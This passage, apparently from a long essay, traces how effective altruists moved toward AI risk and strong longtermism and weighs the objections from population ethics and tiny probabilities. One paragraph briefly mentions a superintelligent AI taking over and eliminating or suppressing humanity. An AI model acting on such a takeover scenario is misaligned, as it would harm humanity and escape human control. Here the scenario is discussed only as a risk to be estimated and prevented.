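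Some effective altruists objected that the framework favours neglected problems too readily. The usual reason to prefer them is that the first donors take the best opportunities and leave worse ones for later donors. But some work has increasing returns, so a dollar may do more good where others have already given a lot. A vaccine that costs $100 million to develop helps nobody if the money runs out at $10 million, and a campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has nearly enough votes.

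The formula can account for this, because tractability means the effect of the *next* 1 per cent of resources, which would be close to zero for the unfinished vaccine. A donor who can pay the whole $100 million can also assess the vaccine as a single purchase. But people often use the three criteria as a checklist and repeat the mistake by giving a cause credit simply for being neglected.

It is also unclear whether the formula helps at all. Its three parts multiply to give good done per dollar, so splitting that figure up is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. For malaria they are not, because evaluators can estimate the cost of saving a life directly. For AI, it is hard to say what solving 1 per cent of the problem would mean. An excellent project in a crowded cause can also do more good than an ordinary one in a neglected cause. The usual reply is that donors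 should use the framework to draw up a shortlist of causes and then compare actual projects.

Neglect can also be a bad sign, because well-informed people may have looked at a problem and concluded that there is nothing useful to do. For several years Karnofsky suspected that this was why AI researchers ignored the Institute.

### The missing experts

Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) describes how he gave up that suspicion. In 2012 he had assumed that any very important topic would have recognised experts. He thought that if AI researchers did not endorse the Institute's arguments, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that these involved something like the difference between tools and agents.

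In 2013 Holden Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He learned from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger from AI, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He was still wary of making extinction a special category. In a January 2014 conversation about existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks more broadly. By June he guessed that the inactivity on AI was a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

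That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger that people could not control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to what the Institute had been saying for years without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, agreed that aligning machines' goals with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

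In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangers from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter that followed called for research to make AI safe and beneficial. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But after reading it and hearing reports from the conference, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

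He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger than Bostrom and the staff of Yudkowsky's institute. This was a reasonable response to what he had seen, but it is weaker evidence than an endorsement by independent experts would have been. AI researchers may have lacked a good reply because they had never considered the question. And if most of the people who have thought hardest about a danger were already worried about it, an outsider has little to check their conclusions against.

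Technical developments also changed his mind. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produced systems whose reasoning was very hard to inspect, and his hope for tools had relied partly on people being able to see how the tools reached their answers.

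### The 2015 conference and Matthews's criticism

In the summer of 2015, effective altruists held their main conference, EA Global, at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. Its best-known session was a panel on the dangers of AI with Bostrom, Russell and Elon Musk. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who considered himself an effective altruist and gave to GiveWell's charities, attended and left worried. He reported that talk of existential risk, particularly from AI, had dominated the event, and that global poverty had come to seem almost an afterthought.

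He objected that some attendees used arithmetic like Bostrom's, in which even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction does more good than any work on poverty. The comparison depends on how much a donation to AI research reduces the risk, and nobody knew whether that was a minute amount or an unimaginably smaller one. He also distrusted the conclusion that the best way to save the world was to do more computer science, because the participants who had persuaded one another of it were mostly white men, many of them from the technology industry.

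Karnofsky had once made a similar complaint about tiny probabilities. By 2016 he thought it did not apply to the leading researchers, who generally tried to show that their key scenarios had a probability of at least 1 per cent, and sometimes at least 10 per cent. That answers only part of Matthews's objection. A 10 per cent chance of disaster makes the problem large, but donating another $1,000 might still not make the disaster any less likely. Matthews mostly doubts tractability, whereas the table above counts the probability under scale.

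His point about the participants was a good reason for outsiders to examine the argument. Karnofsky was better placed than most to do this, since he had a background in finance, had publicly rejected the Institute's case, and could recommend grants in any field. But he was not fully independent. By 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had influenced him, but thought the effect was relatively minor.

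### Giving without measured results

Karnofsky's criteria favoured neglected causes. As he came to believe in AI risk as a cause, he wondered whether it was still neglected, because it was attracting new attention and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. During 2015 Open Philanthropy examined the Institute's plans for the money and added funds of its own. It also hired the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey the whole field. Karnofsky meanwhile changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world. In a May 2016 post he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years, and called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

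He also changed his mind about how people do good. When he co-founded GiveWell, he thought that reasoning alone was very unreliable, and that good ideas came from trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting it many times. Work on preventing extinction offered almost none of this feedback. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that history had made him less strict about this. His staff had reviewed 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many were impressive, how little feedback some of the donors had received, and how closely the results matched their aims. Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had produced great value through long-term bets, with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had used simple arguments to defend equal rights for women and the decriminalisation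 of homosexual acts long before most people accepted either.

One objection to these examples is that people remember the bold thinkers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky had warned donors about the same bias in 2012, when he said that people judge new charities by the famous ones that succeeded. In 2016 he answered that many of the successes came from a few very large foundations, so they were unlikely to be the lucky survivors of a huge number of attempts. This answer works much better for the foundations than for Bentham, since few people now read his less successful contemporaries. Karnofsky called his reasons "far from conclusive". He still thought that giving to GiveWell's top charities was wise for people with little time, and he rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations must give elsewhere.

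Open Philanthropy was by then the movement's largest funder, spending the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants to AI work grew quickly and included $30 million for the laboratory OpenAI in 2017. Karnofsky had also decided to fund the movement's growth, and put Beckstead in charge of those grants.

### Gleiberman's charge that poverty was a public face

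Many people outside the movement saw this as a sudden change of direction. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the movement's leaders had been committed from the start to preventing extinction and to a wider programme of using technology to transform humanity. In her view, they talked about poverty to the public because it made the movement credible and attracted recruits, some of whom they could then introduce to their real priorities. She followed the movement's websites for four years and analysed 4,836 public texts, but interviewed none of its members because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another.

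There is strong evidence that the interest in preventing extinction came early. Toby Ord was working with Nick Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped to make its first logo. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credited with introducing him to the measures used to compare health programmes, argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives. William MacAskill wrote approvingly in 2012 that new members often began with poverty or animal suffering and were later persuaded to care about existential risk.

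Beckstead fits her account particularly well. In 2010 he helped found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University, and spoke to the press about giving to poor people in distant countries. By 2011 his doctoral work was about existential risk, and an extract from it won a contest at Bostrom's institute.

The idea of a hidden plan fits Karnofsky much less well. He co-founded GiveWell the year he first heard about the danger from AI, and for years he put little weight on it. In 2012 he published thousands of words urging donors not to fund the best-known organisation working on it, which would have made no sense if he had secretly meant to direct them towards AI. His 2016 account is a recollection and could be flattering, but it agrees with what he wrote in 2010, 2012 and 2014. He also recalled that altruism did not seem central to the people who told him about AI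 in 2007, and that he only gradually came to associate them with altruism, from 2010 onwards. This supports Gleiberman's claim that concern about AI was there early. It also suggests that two groups with different interests gradually came together, which is hard to reconcile with a single group hiding one plan.

Giving What We Can is also a difficulty for Gleiberman's account. She quotes its early pledge, in which members promised to give a tenth of their income to the organisations that could best use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". A lifelong pledge to donate to the poor is an odd way to raise money for AI research. Ord and MacAskill could simply have cared about both causes, and Gleiberman does not doubt that the movement's members sincerely want to do good.

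The leaders did not keep their interest in extinction secret. Beckstead asked Karnofsky about existential risks in a public comment on GiveWell's blog in June 2010, and MacAskill discussed them on open forums. Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". Her evidence shows that several founders cared about extinction before the movement had a name, and that they said far more about poverty when they spoke to the general public. It does not show that they regarded poverty mainly as a way to draw people in. Still, someone who joined after hearing only about bednets could fairly complain that nobody had mentioned what many of the leaders thought was more important.

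## 2013 to 2021: The argument from future generations

While Karnofsky was deciding what he thought about AI, philosophers close to the movement were developing a general argument for putting future people first. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead argued that what matters most is to do what is best, in expectation, for the path our descendants will follow over the coming millions, billions or trillions of years. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, identify two of his premises, that humanity may survive that long and that, if it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. If people today can also change humanity's path slightly, that change will affect far more lives than anything else they do.

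Beckstead's conclusion covers any lasting improvement, while Bostrom's paper of the same year was about existential risk. Bostrom again defended Maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of an okay outcome, this time supporting it with an estimate that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10<sup>32</sup> 100-year lives, or 10<sup>52</sup> if the minds ran on computers. The rule is simple, but it ignores the difference between an okay future and a much better one.

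### What strong longtermism claims

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most careful version of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They go beyond longtermism to defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. The far future here means everything after some distant date, such as a century from now. The choices are how a society or a donor spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses.

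Their axiological version, which is about the value of options, holds that in those choices every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The deontic version is about duty, and holds that people ought to choose such an option.

To establish the axiological claim, Greaves and MacAskill have to show that some option does many times more good for the far future than any option does for the near future. Suppose, with invented figures, that no option does more than 1 unit of good within the next century, and that some option does 100 units of good after that without harming anyone sooner. The best option overall is then worth at least 100 units. Any option within 10 per cent of the best is worth at least 90, and at most 1 of those units can come from the next century, so at least 89 must come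 later. For an option to do so much more good later, the expected future must be very large and the option must have a lasting effect on it. The deontic claim also needs a premise that connects how much good an option does with what people ought to do.

### The size of the future

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a deliberately cautious estimate of the expected number of future people. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving until the earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A future of that length would last 10<sup>7</sup> centuries and contain 10<sup>17</sup> people. A 0.1 per cent chance of it adds 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, to the expected number, over 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

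*The Case for Strong Longtermism* also reaches 10<sup>14</sup>, but by assuming that humanity will last a million years, again with ten billion people per century. That lifespan is within the normal range for a mammal species. Greaves and MacAskill treat 10<sup>14</sup> as their lowest estimate, but they think any reasonable figure is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, ten billion times higher.

The difference comes from small chances of enormous populations. A 50 per cent chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Greaves and MacAskill also consider that humanity might settle other planets and that computers might run conscious minds. They borrow scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, in which biological humans living throughout the Milky Way would number 10<sup>36</sup> over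 time and digital minds 10<sup>45</sup>. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the biological scenario is enough to bring the expected number to 10<sup>24</sup>.

To show that such a chance is not too generous, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether you would be more surprised to win the lottery or to learn that our civilisation had spread across many solar systems. Most people would probably find the lottery win more surprising. But feelings of surprise are a poor way to distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a trillion, and the expected population differs by a factor of a million between them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the argument should not depend entirely on speculative scenarios, so they also report results for expected populations of 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>. The lower figure leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

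All these figures give a life equal weight whenever it is lived. If welfare counted for 1 per cent less with each year of delay, a steady population that lasted forever would count for about as much as a single century does without discounting, and the argument would fail. Greaves and colleagues defend equal weight by comparing saving one person from torture in ten years with saving two people from torture in a hundred years. It seems clear that one should save the two. Greaves and MacAskill call equal weight almost universal among moral philosophers, but only 38 per cent of economists who specialise in discounting agreed with it in a survey they cite.

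### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

A huge future gives people a reason to act only if they can affect it, and the effects of most actions become impossible to predict. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is lasting in the same way, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival also tends to last, though less reliably, so anyone who lowers the risk of extinction now can expect the benefit to continue. Critics later questioned whether the benefit would last long if the risk stays high in future centuries.

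Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets as their standard for near-term good. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. This standard leaves out any long-run effects of saving those lives, and it leaves out animal charities, which might do more good per dollar. The table shows how many lives they estimate $100 would save in expectation, for each estimate of the future population.

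| | 10<sup>14</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

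The asteroid estimates have the most evidence behind them. NASA's survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked over 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Finding any remaining asteroids wider than 10 kilometres would cost at most another $1.2 billion. The chance that one of these hits the earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that people could reduce that chance by a twentieth if they had warning. In *Summary*, Thornley puts the resulting fall in extinction risk at 1 in 300 billion.

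Greaves and MacAskill base their pandemic estimate on work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who put the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50, depending on the method. They discard the method they consider most flawed and average the other two, which give lower results, to get about 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1 per cent of this risk. This may understate how much the same money could reduce the risk, because the programme would improve health care in general rather than target the pathogens most likely to cause extinction.

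They consider two dangers from AI. A superintelligent system might take over and eliminate or permanently suppress humanity, or an authoritarian leader might use one to rule the world and then pass control to a system that shares his goals. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent this century, well below the median of 5 per cent in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes, which would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They cite no study for the 1 per cent and say no hard quantitative evidence exists.

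If the expected future population is 10<sup>14</sup>, AI safety is the only option in the table that donors can still fund and that beats malaria nets, which it does by a factor of 4,000. This assumes that $1 billion would prevent 1 in 100 of the catastrophes, and the advantage would disappear if it prevented fewer than 1 in 400,000. Greaves and MacAskill think such pessimism is unreasonable, but they acknowledge that others disagree. If the expected population is 10<sup>24</sup>, nearly any estimate favours the far future, but the conclusion then depends on tiny chances of vast populations.

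Even the asteroid figures vary widely. In their other 2021 paper, written with Thornley, Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, that saves a life for $400. On the same population estimate, finding the remaining large asteroids costs over $3 million per life. The deflection figure is lower because it is based on a risk of extinction about 15,000 times higher and a programme that removes half of that risk rather than a twentieth.

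Greaves and MacAskill also answer people who distrust all these numbers. They argue that a society could pay for research into which projects help the far future, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. A sceptic therefore has to claim both that today's projects are useless and that nobody will find a better one. This makes scepticism harder to sustain, but it supports research and saving rather than any particular way of preventing extinction.

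MacAskill gave a less numerical case to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He had come to the subject through his concern about poverty, and told Publishers Weekly (*Future People Count*, 2022) that he began by giving over a tenth of his income to global health charities. The book argues that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that people today can make their lives go better. MacAskill judges a change by how good it is, how long it will last, and whether it would have happened anyway. His main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks was not inevitable. He argues that if a future AI system or world government could fix one set of values in place, the values people hold beforehand matter a great deal.

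### People who might never exist

The table counts a person who never exists as a loss equal to a death. On the total view this is right, because a happy life adds the same welfare whether it is saved or created. But Parfit rejected that view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

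Critical-level views avoid that conclusion by counting a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a set level. If the critical level is 1, a new person with a welfare of 3 adds 2 to the value of the world, and a new person with a welfare of 0.5 subtracts 0.5, even though that life is worth living. The case for preventing extinction still holds on this view if future people will on average live well above the critical level. If their lives will be only slightly good, a long future would be bad.

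Person-affecting views are a much greater threat to the argument. Greaves and colleagues summarise them as the position that we should care about "making lives good but not about making good lives". If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later are not worse off, because they never exist.

Many people share part of this intuition. A couple who know that their child would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive it, but they do not seem to have an equally strong reason to conceive a child they know would be happy. But if misery makes the future worse and happiness does not make it better, extinction would be an improvement, because any long future will contain some miserable people.

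In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses an argument from the philosopher John Broome against the idea that creating happy people is neutral. In the example, a woman can have no child, conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who will not. Both children would be happy overall. If creating either child is exactly as good as creating neither, then creating one must be exactly as good as creating the other. But having the child without migraines is plainly better. A defender of neutrality can reply that having a child and having none cannot be ranked, so neither is better and they are not equally good. That avoids the contradiction, but the defender then cannot say how the loss of all future generations compares with other losses.

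Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism does not depend on the claim that extinction is very bad. If AI leads to a populous but oppressive civilisation, many people or conscious machines will exist whatever anyone does now, and AI safety work could make their lives better. On a "wide" person-affecting view, one can match the inhabitants of a good future with those of a bad one and compare their welfare, even though they are different individuals. Narrow views rule out this comparison, because almost any policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so no particular person would be better off in the good future. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views because they imply that a world of misery would be no worse than a world of different, happy people.

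The reply preserves less of the original case than it may seem to. A person-affecting view gives no weight to the future lives prevented by an AI catastrophe that leaves no survivors, and the 0.1 per cent includes those losses. Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate how much of the danger would instead create a large, badly off population. Asteroids and pandemics no longer count in the long-run argument, except for any lasting harm to people who would exist anyway.

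Average views, on which a world is better the higher its average welfare, also seem to make the number of future people irrelevant. Tarsney and Thomas start with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. One could raise everyone to 2, or leave them at 1 and add new people with a welfare of 1.5. The total view favours adding people if there are enough of them. The average view always favours raising the existing people to 2, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average above 1.5.

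But a true average covers everyone, including beings that no choice today can affect. Suppose the world also contains 10<sup>15</sup> animals with a welfare of 0. Raising the ten billion people to 2 then gives an average of about 0.00002, while adding a trillion people with a welfare of 1.5 gives about 0.0015, so adding people is now better on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the unaffected population grows, the average view comes to rank options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the average welfare of that population.

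They argue that the real unaffected population is large enough for this to matter. Past mammals alone number about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. They count each animal for much less than a human because it has a shorter life and fewer neurons, but the total is still equivalent to over a thousand times the present human population. They then compare securing the existence of 10<sup>17</sup> future people with a welfare of 2 to raising the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. On the average view, the first is about twice as valuable as the second if there is no unaffected population, and about 4,000 times as valuable if there are 10<sup>13</sup> unaffected beings at a welfare of 0.

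An average utilitarian could answer that people should consider only those whom their actions might affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that most choices also don't affect most people now alive. Their result implies that the average view counts survival as bad if future people fare worse than past animals and any aliens. It also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which many people adopt an average view to avoid. Tarsney and Thomas compare outcomes that are certain, so they leave open how an average view should treat a small reduction in risk.

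### Whether the future will be good

Someone who accepts the total view may still expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness, in which case preventing extinction would do harm. MacAskill argues in his book for some optimism, because people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things just because they are bad. This is a reason to expect a powerful civilisation to deliberately create more good than bad.

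However, much of the suffering that people cause is not deliberate. Farmers confine hens because it makes eggs cheaper, not because they want hens to suffer. In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), where philosophers and economists introduced their recent work, Heather Browning and Walter Veit point out that people kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever lived. They argue that if the future is important because of the numbers involved, animals probably matter at least as much as humans. They recommend changing values and institutions so that future societies take animals' interests seriously, but they do not conclude that humanity's future will be bad.

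Greaves and MacAskill answer the pessimist much as they answer people with person-affecting views. If a long-lasting civilisation is coming anyway, work on AI can improve it, even if it would still be worse than nothing. A pessimist who accepts this can be a strong longtermist without wanting to prevent extinction. But such a pessimist would have long-run reasons to oppose asteroid detection, so the reply supports strong longtermism better than it supports the movement's usual priorities.

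### Duties to people alive now

Even if helping the far future does the most good, people might not be obligated to do it. Greaves and colleagues address this by adapting Singer's example of a child in a pond. If a child asks you to wade in and fetch her football, you don't have to, even though her joy may outweigh the damage to your clothes. But you do have to wade in if she is drowning, because much more is at stake relative to your sacrifice. They conclude that morality requires people to choose an option when it has much better effects than the others and demands little more sacrifice. Someone who has already decided to give away $1,000 sacrifices no more by giving it to prevent pandemics than by giving it to buy malaria nets.

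Greaves and MacAskill limit the principle to cases without serious wrongdoing. They deny that it would justify atrocities, because the prohibition on them is very strong and there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. They leave open how much people must give, but think rich societies give far less than any plausible limit.

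Another objection is that many tiny benefits do not add up to a strong duty. A $1,000 donation to AI safety barely improves each future person's prospects, while the same money spent on bed nets might save a child from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made almost no difference to any one person's prospects, yet may well have had a duty to fight. Likewise, governments must act on climate change even though most of the people it will harm have not been born and any policy will change who they are.

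These examples show that small effects on many people can create duties, but not that those duties outweigh a duty to save particular people who need help now. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a note that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identifiable lives. The donor in their main case does pass up such a chance, at least if the children the nets would protect count as identifiable.

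People may also owe more to their contemporaries than to strangers in the distant future, just as many think they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. In Tremlett's thread, Stefan Schubert reports experiments in which Americans who favoured their compatriots were also more likely to favour people now alive. Participants had a weaker preference for a national charity over a global one when the people in need would live centuries from now. These experiments show what people believe about their duties, but they don't establish whether those beliefs are right. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable preference for contemporaries would be strong enough to outweigh the number of future people.

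*Longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, borrows the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's point that causing harm seems worse than failing to produce a benefit. Someone who takes this view could think it seriously wrong to harm future people by releasing a dangerous virus or leaving behind toxic waste, without accepting a duty to make the future as good as possible. This view supports strict rules for the companies and governments that create the dangers, but gives an ordinary donor less reason to put the far future first.

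### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard case for strong longtermism supports only a minimal version, which holds that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that effects on it determine the best option in nearly every choice, and that this would stay true for decades even if the world spent over half its income on improving it.

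How much the world should spend on reducing existential risk depends heavily on how cost-effective the work is. Greaves and Tarsney assume that spending on existential risk and on consumption both have logarithmic returns, which means that an extra dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. The world spends about 0.001 per cent of its income on existential risk. If an extra dollar of that spending now does 10 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year, the advantage disappears once spending rises tenfold, to 0.01 per cent. Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take about 4 per cent of world income, which is 400 times as much. The best division of all income would keep that ratio, so existential risk would get only about a quarter of one per cent.

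If the extra dollar now does 10,000 times as much good, the advantage lasts until spending reaches 10 per cent, and the best division is to spend about 71 per cent of world income on existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney report that longtermists disagree about whether the advantage is nearer 10 or 10,000, and they think either figure is consistent with the evidence. Their model is a simplification, and they doubt that a society could stay stable if it cut back health care, leisure and the arts to employ most of its workers on reducing risk. They also suggest that at high levels of spending, the best remaining ways to reduce risk might be good government and education, which would help people now alive.

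Greaves and Tarsney are similarly unsure that the far future matters to everyday choices. A nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive, which might raise economic growth and so affect the distant future. That faint effect could outweigh the taste of the food if the stakes are astronomical, but probably not if they are merely large. Apart from reducing existential risk, the options they find most promising are investing for later use and settling space. They are less convinced by faster economic growth, because living standards on earth may eventually reach a ceiling, and growth now would only mean reaching it sooner. They add that if reducing technological risk turns out to be the only good way to help the far future, it would be more informative to say so than to talk about longtermism.

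Others later took up several of these points. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects 30 chapters by supporters and critics. Toby Ord's chapter represents humanity's future as a curve showing the value of each moment, with the total value as the area under it. The benefit of bringing every future achievement forward by a year does not grow with the length of the future, whereas the benefit of reducing existential risk does. If progress also brings forward humanity's end by a year, it does harm. Ord concludes that general progress rarely competes in value with reducing existential risk, though speeding up some fields relative to others might. In another chapter, *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

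The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether extinction deserves special priority among catastrophes. Suppose a disaster kills 10 per cent of the population. If humanity recovers and loses only 2 per cent of its future lives, the share of future lives lost is small relative to the share of people killed. If the population instead stays 10 per cent smaller forever, a tenth of all present and future lives are lost, and the disaster is as bad as extinction per person killed. Extinction therefore deserves special priority only if humanity would at least partly recover from smaller disasters, as Parfit's comparison assumed.

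Alexandrie and Eden examined three models of how populations grow. If a disaster kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only the model in which population depends on resources per person clearly predicts recovery. If a disaster destroys people, equipment and natural resources in the same proportion, none of the three predicts recovery, because the survivors have as much of everything per person as before and so no economic reason to have more children. The models may leave out other causes of recovery, and Alexandrie and Eden claim only that recovery is not guaranteed. But if it is unlikely, preventing a pandemic that would kill a tenth of humanity could do as much for future generations, per death averted, as preventing one that would kill everyone.

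## 2016 to 2025: Objections from tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects

The argument for putting future generations first rests on multiplying a small change in the probability of extinction by an enormous number of possible lives. One objection is that tiny chances of vast rewards should not influence decisions so much. Another is that people cannot foresee the long-run effects of their actions well enough to do the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill count both among the weakest points in their case for strong longtermism.

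### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the first problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth more than any earthly reward. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that assigned a probability to every scenario, however far-fetched, and maximised expected value. The stakes in outlandish scenarios were so large that slight differences in their probabilities would determine what the AI did, whereas a person would dismiss those scenarios and plan for what was likely to happen.

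Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal’s mugging*, in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him the next day. According to *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, so he would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics.

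Pascal could reply that the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. But this helps only if Pascal's belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If the mugger promises ten times as much and Pascal finds this half as likely, the expected value is still five times as high.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, retells Pascal's mugging without the magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, citing the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's future. If the expected number of future people is 10<sup>24</sup>, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, then buying a pint with a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of preventing extinction is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. It is hard to be sure that the chance is lower.

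### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Theories that avoid these results have serious problems too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) ask you to imagine being on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and you die that night.

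Each swap seemed like an improvement, but you should not have ended up with the last ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles must be one of the following:

- **Reckless:** it gives up any sure good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a good that is large enough.
- **Timid:** at some point it refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of success, however much larger the prize becomes.
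- **Intransitive:** it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof starts with a prize that is certain. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a small drop in its probability. Repeating this trade brings the probability as close to zero as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the final long shot must be better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

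Expected value combined with the total view is reckless, because each extra happy life adds the same amount of value without limit. Recklessness is often called fanaticism. It causes problems when a gamble has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. The gamble is then better than any prize it could pay, so whatever you won, you would rather give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.

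One can avoid recklessness by putting an upper limit on how good things can get. But if the world is already close to the limit, nothing anyone does can improve it much. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might then be a trivial improvement because life went very well in a distant galaxy long ago. A limit can also produce extreme caution. Suppose a coin toss gives you either 10<sup>10</sup> years of happiness or an hour of misery. If 10<sup>10</sup> years is near the limit, you should refuse a change that raises the prize to 10<sup>80</sup> years but adds one second of misery if you lose.

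Intransitive theories avoid both problems, but they can leave a person with no best choice. If each of the devil's tickets is better than the one before and the first is better than the last, then every ticket is worse than some other ticket.

### Ignoring small probabilities

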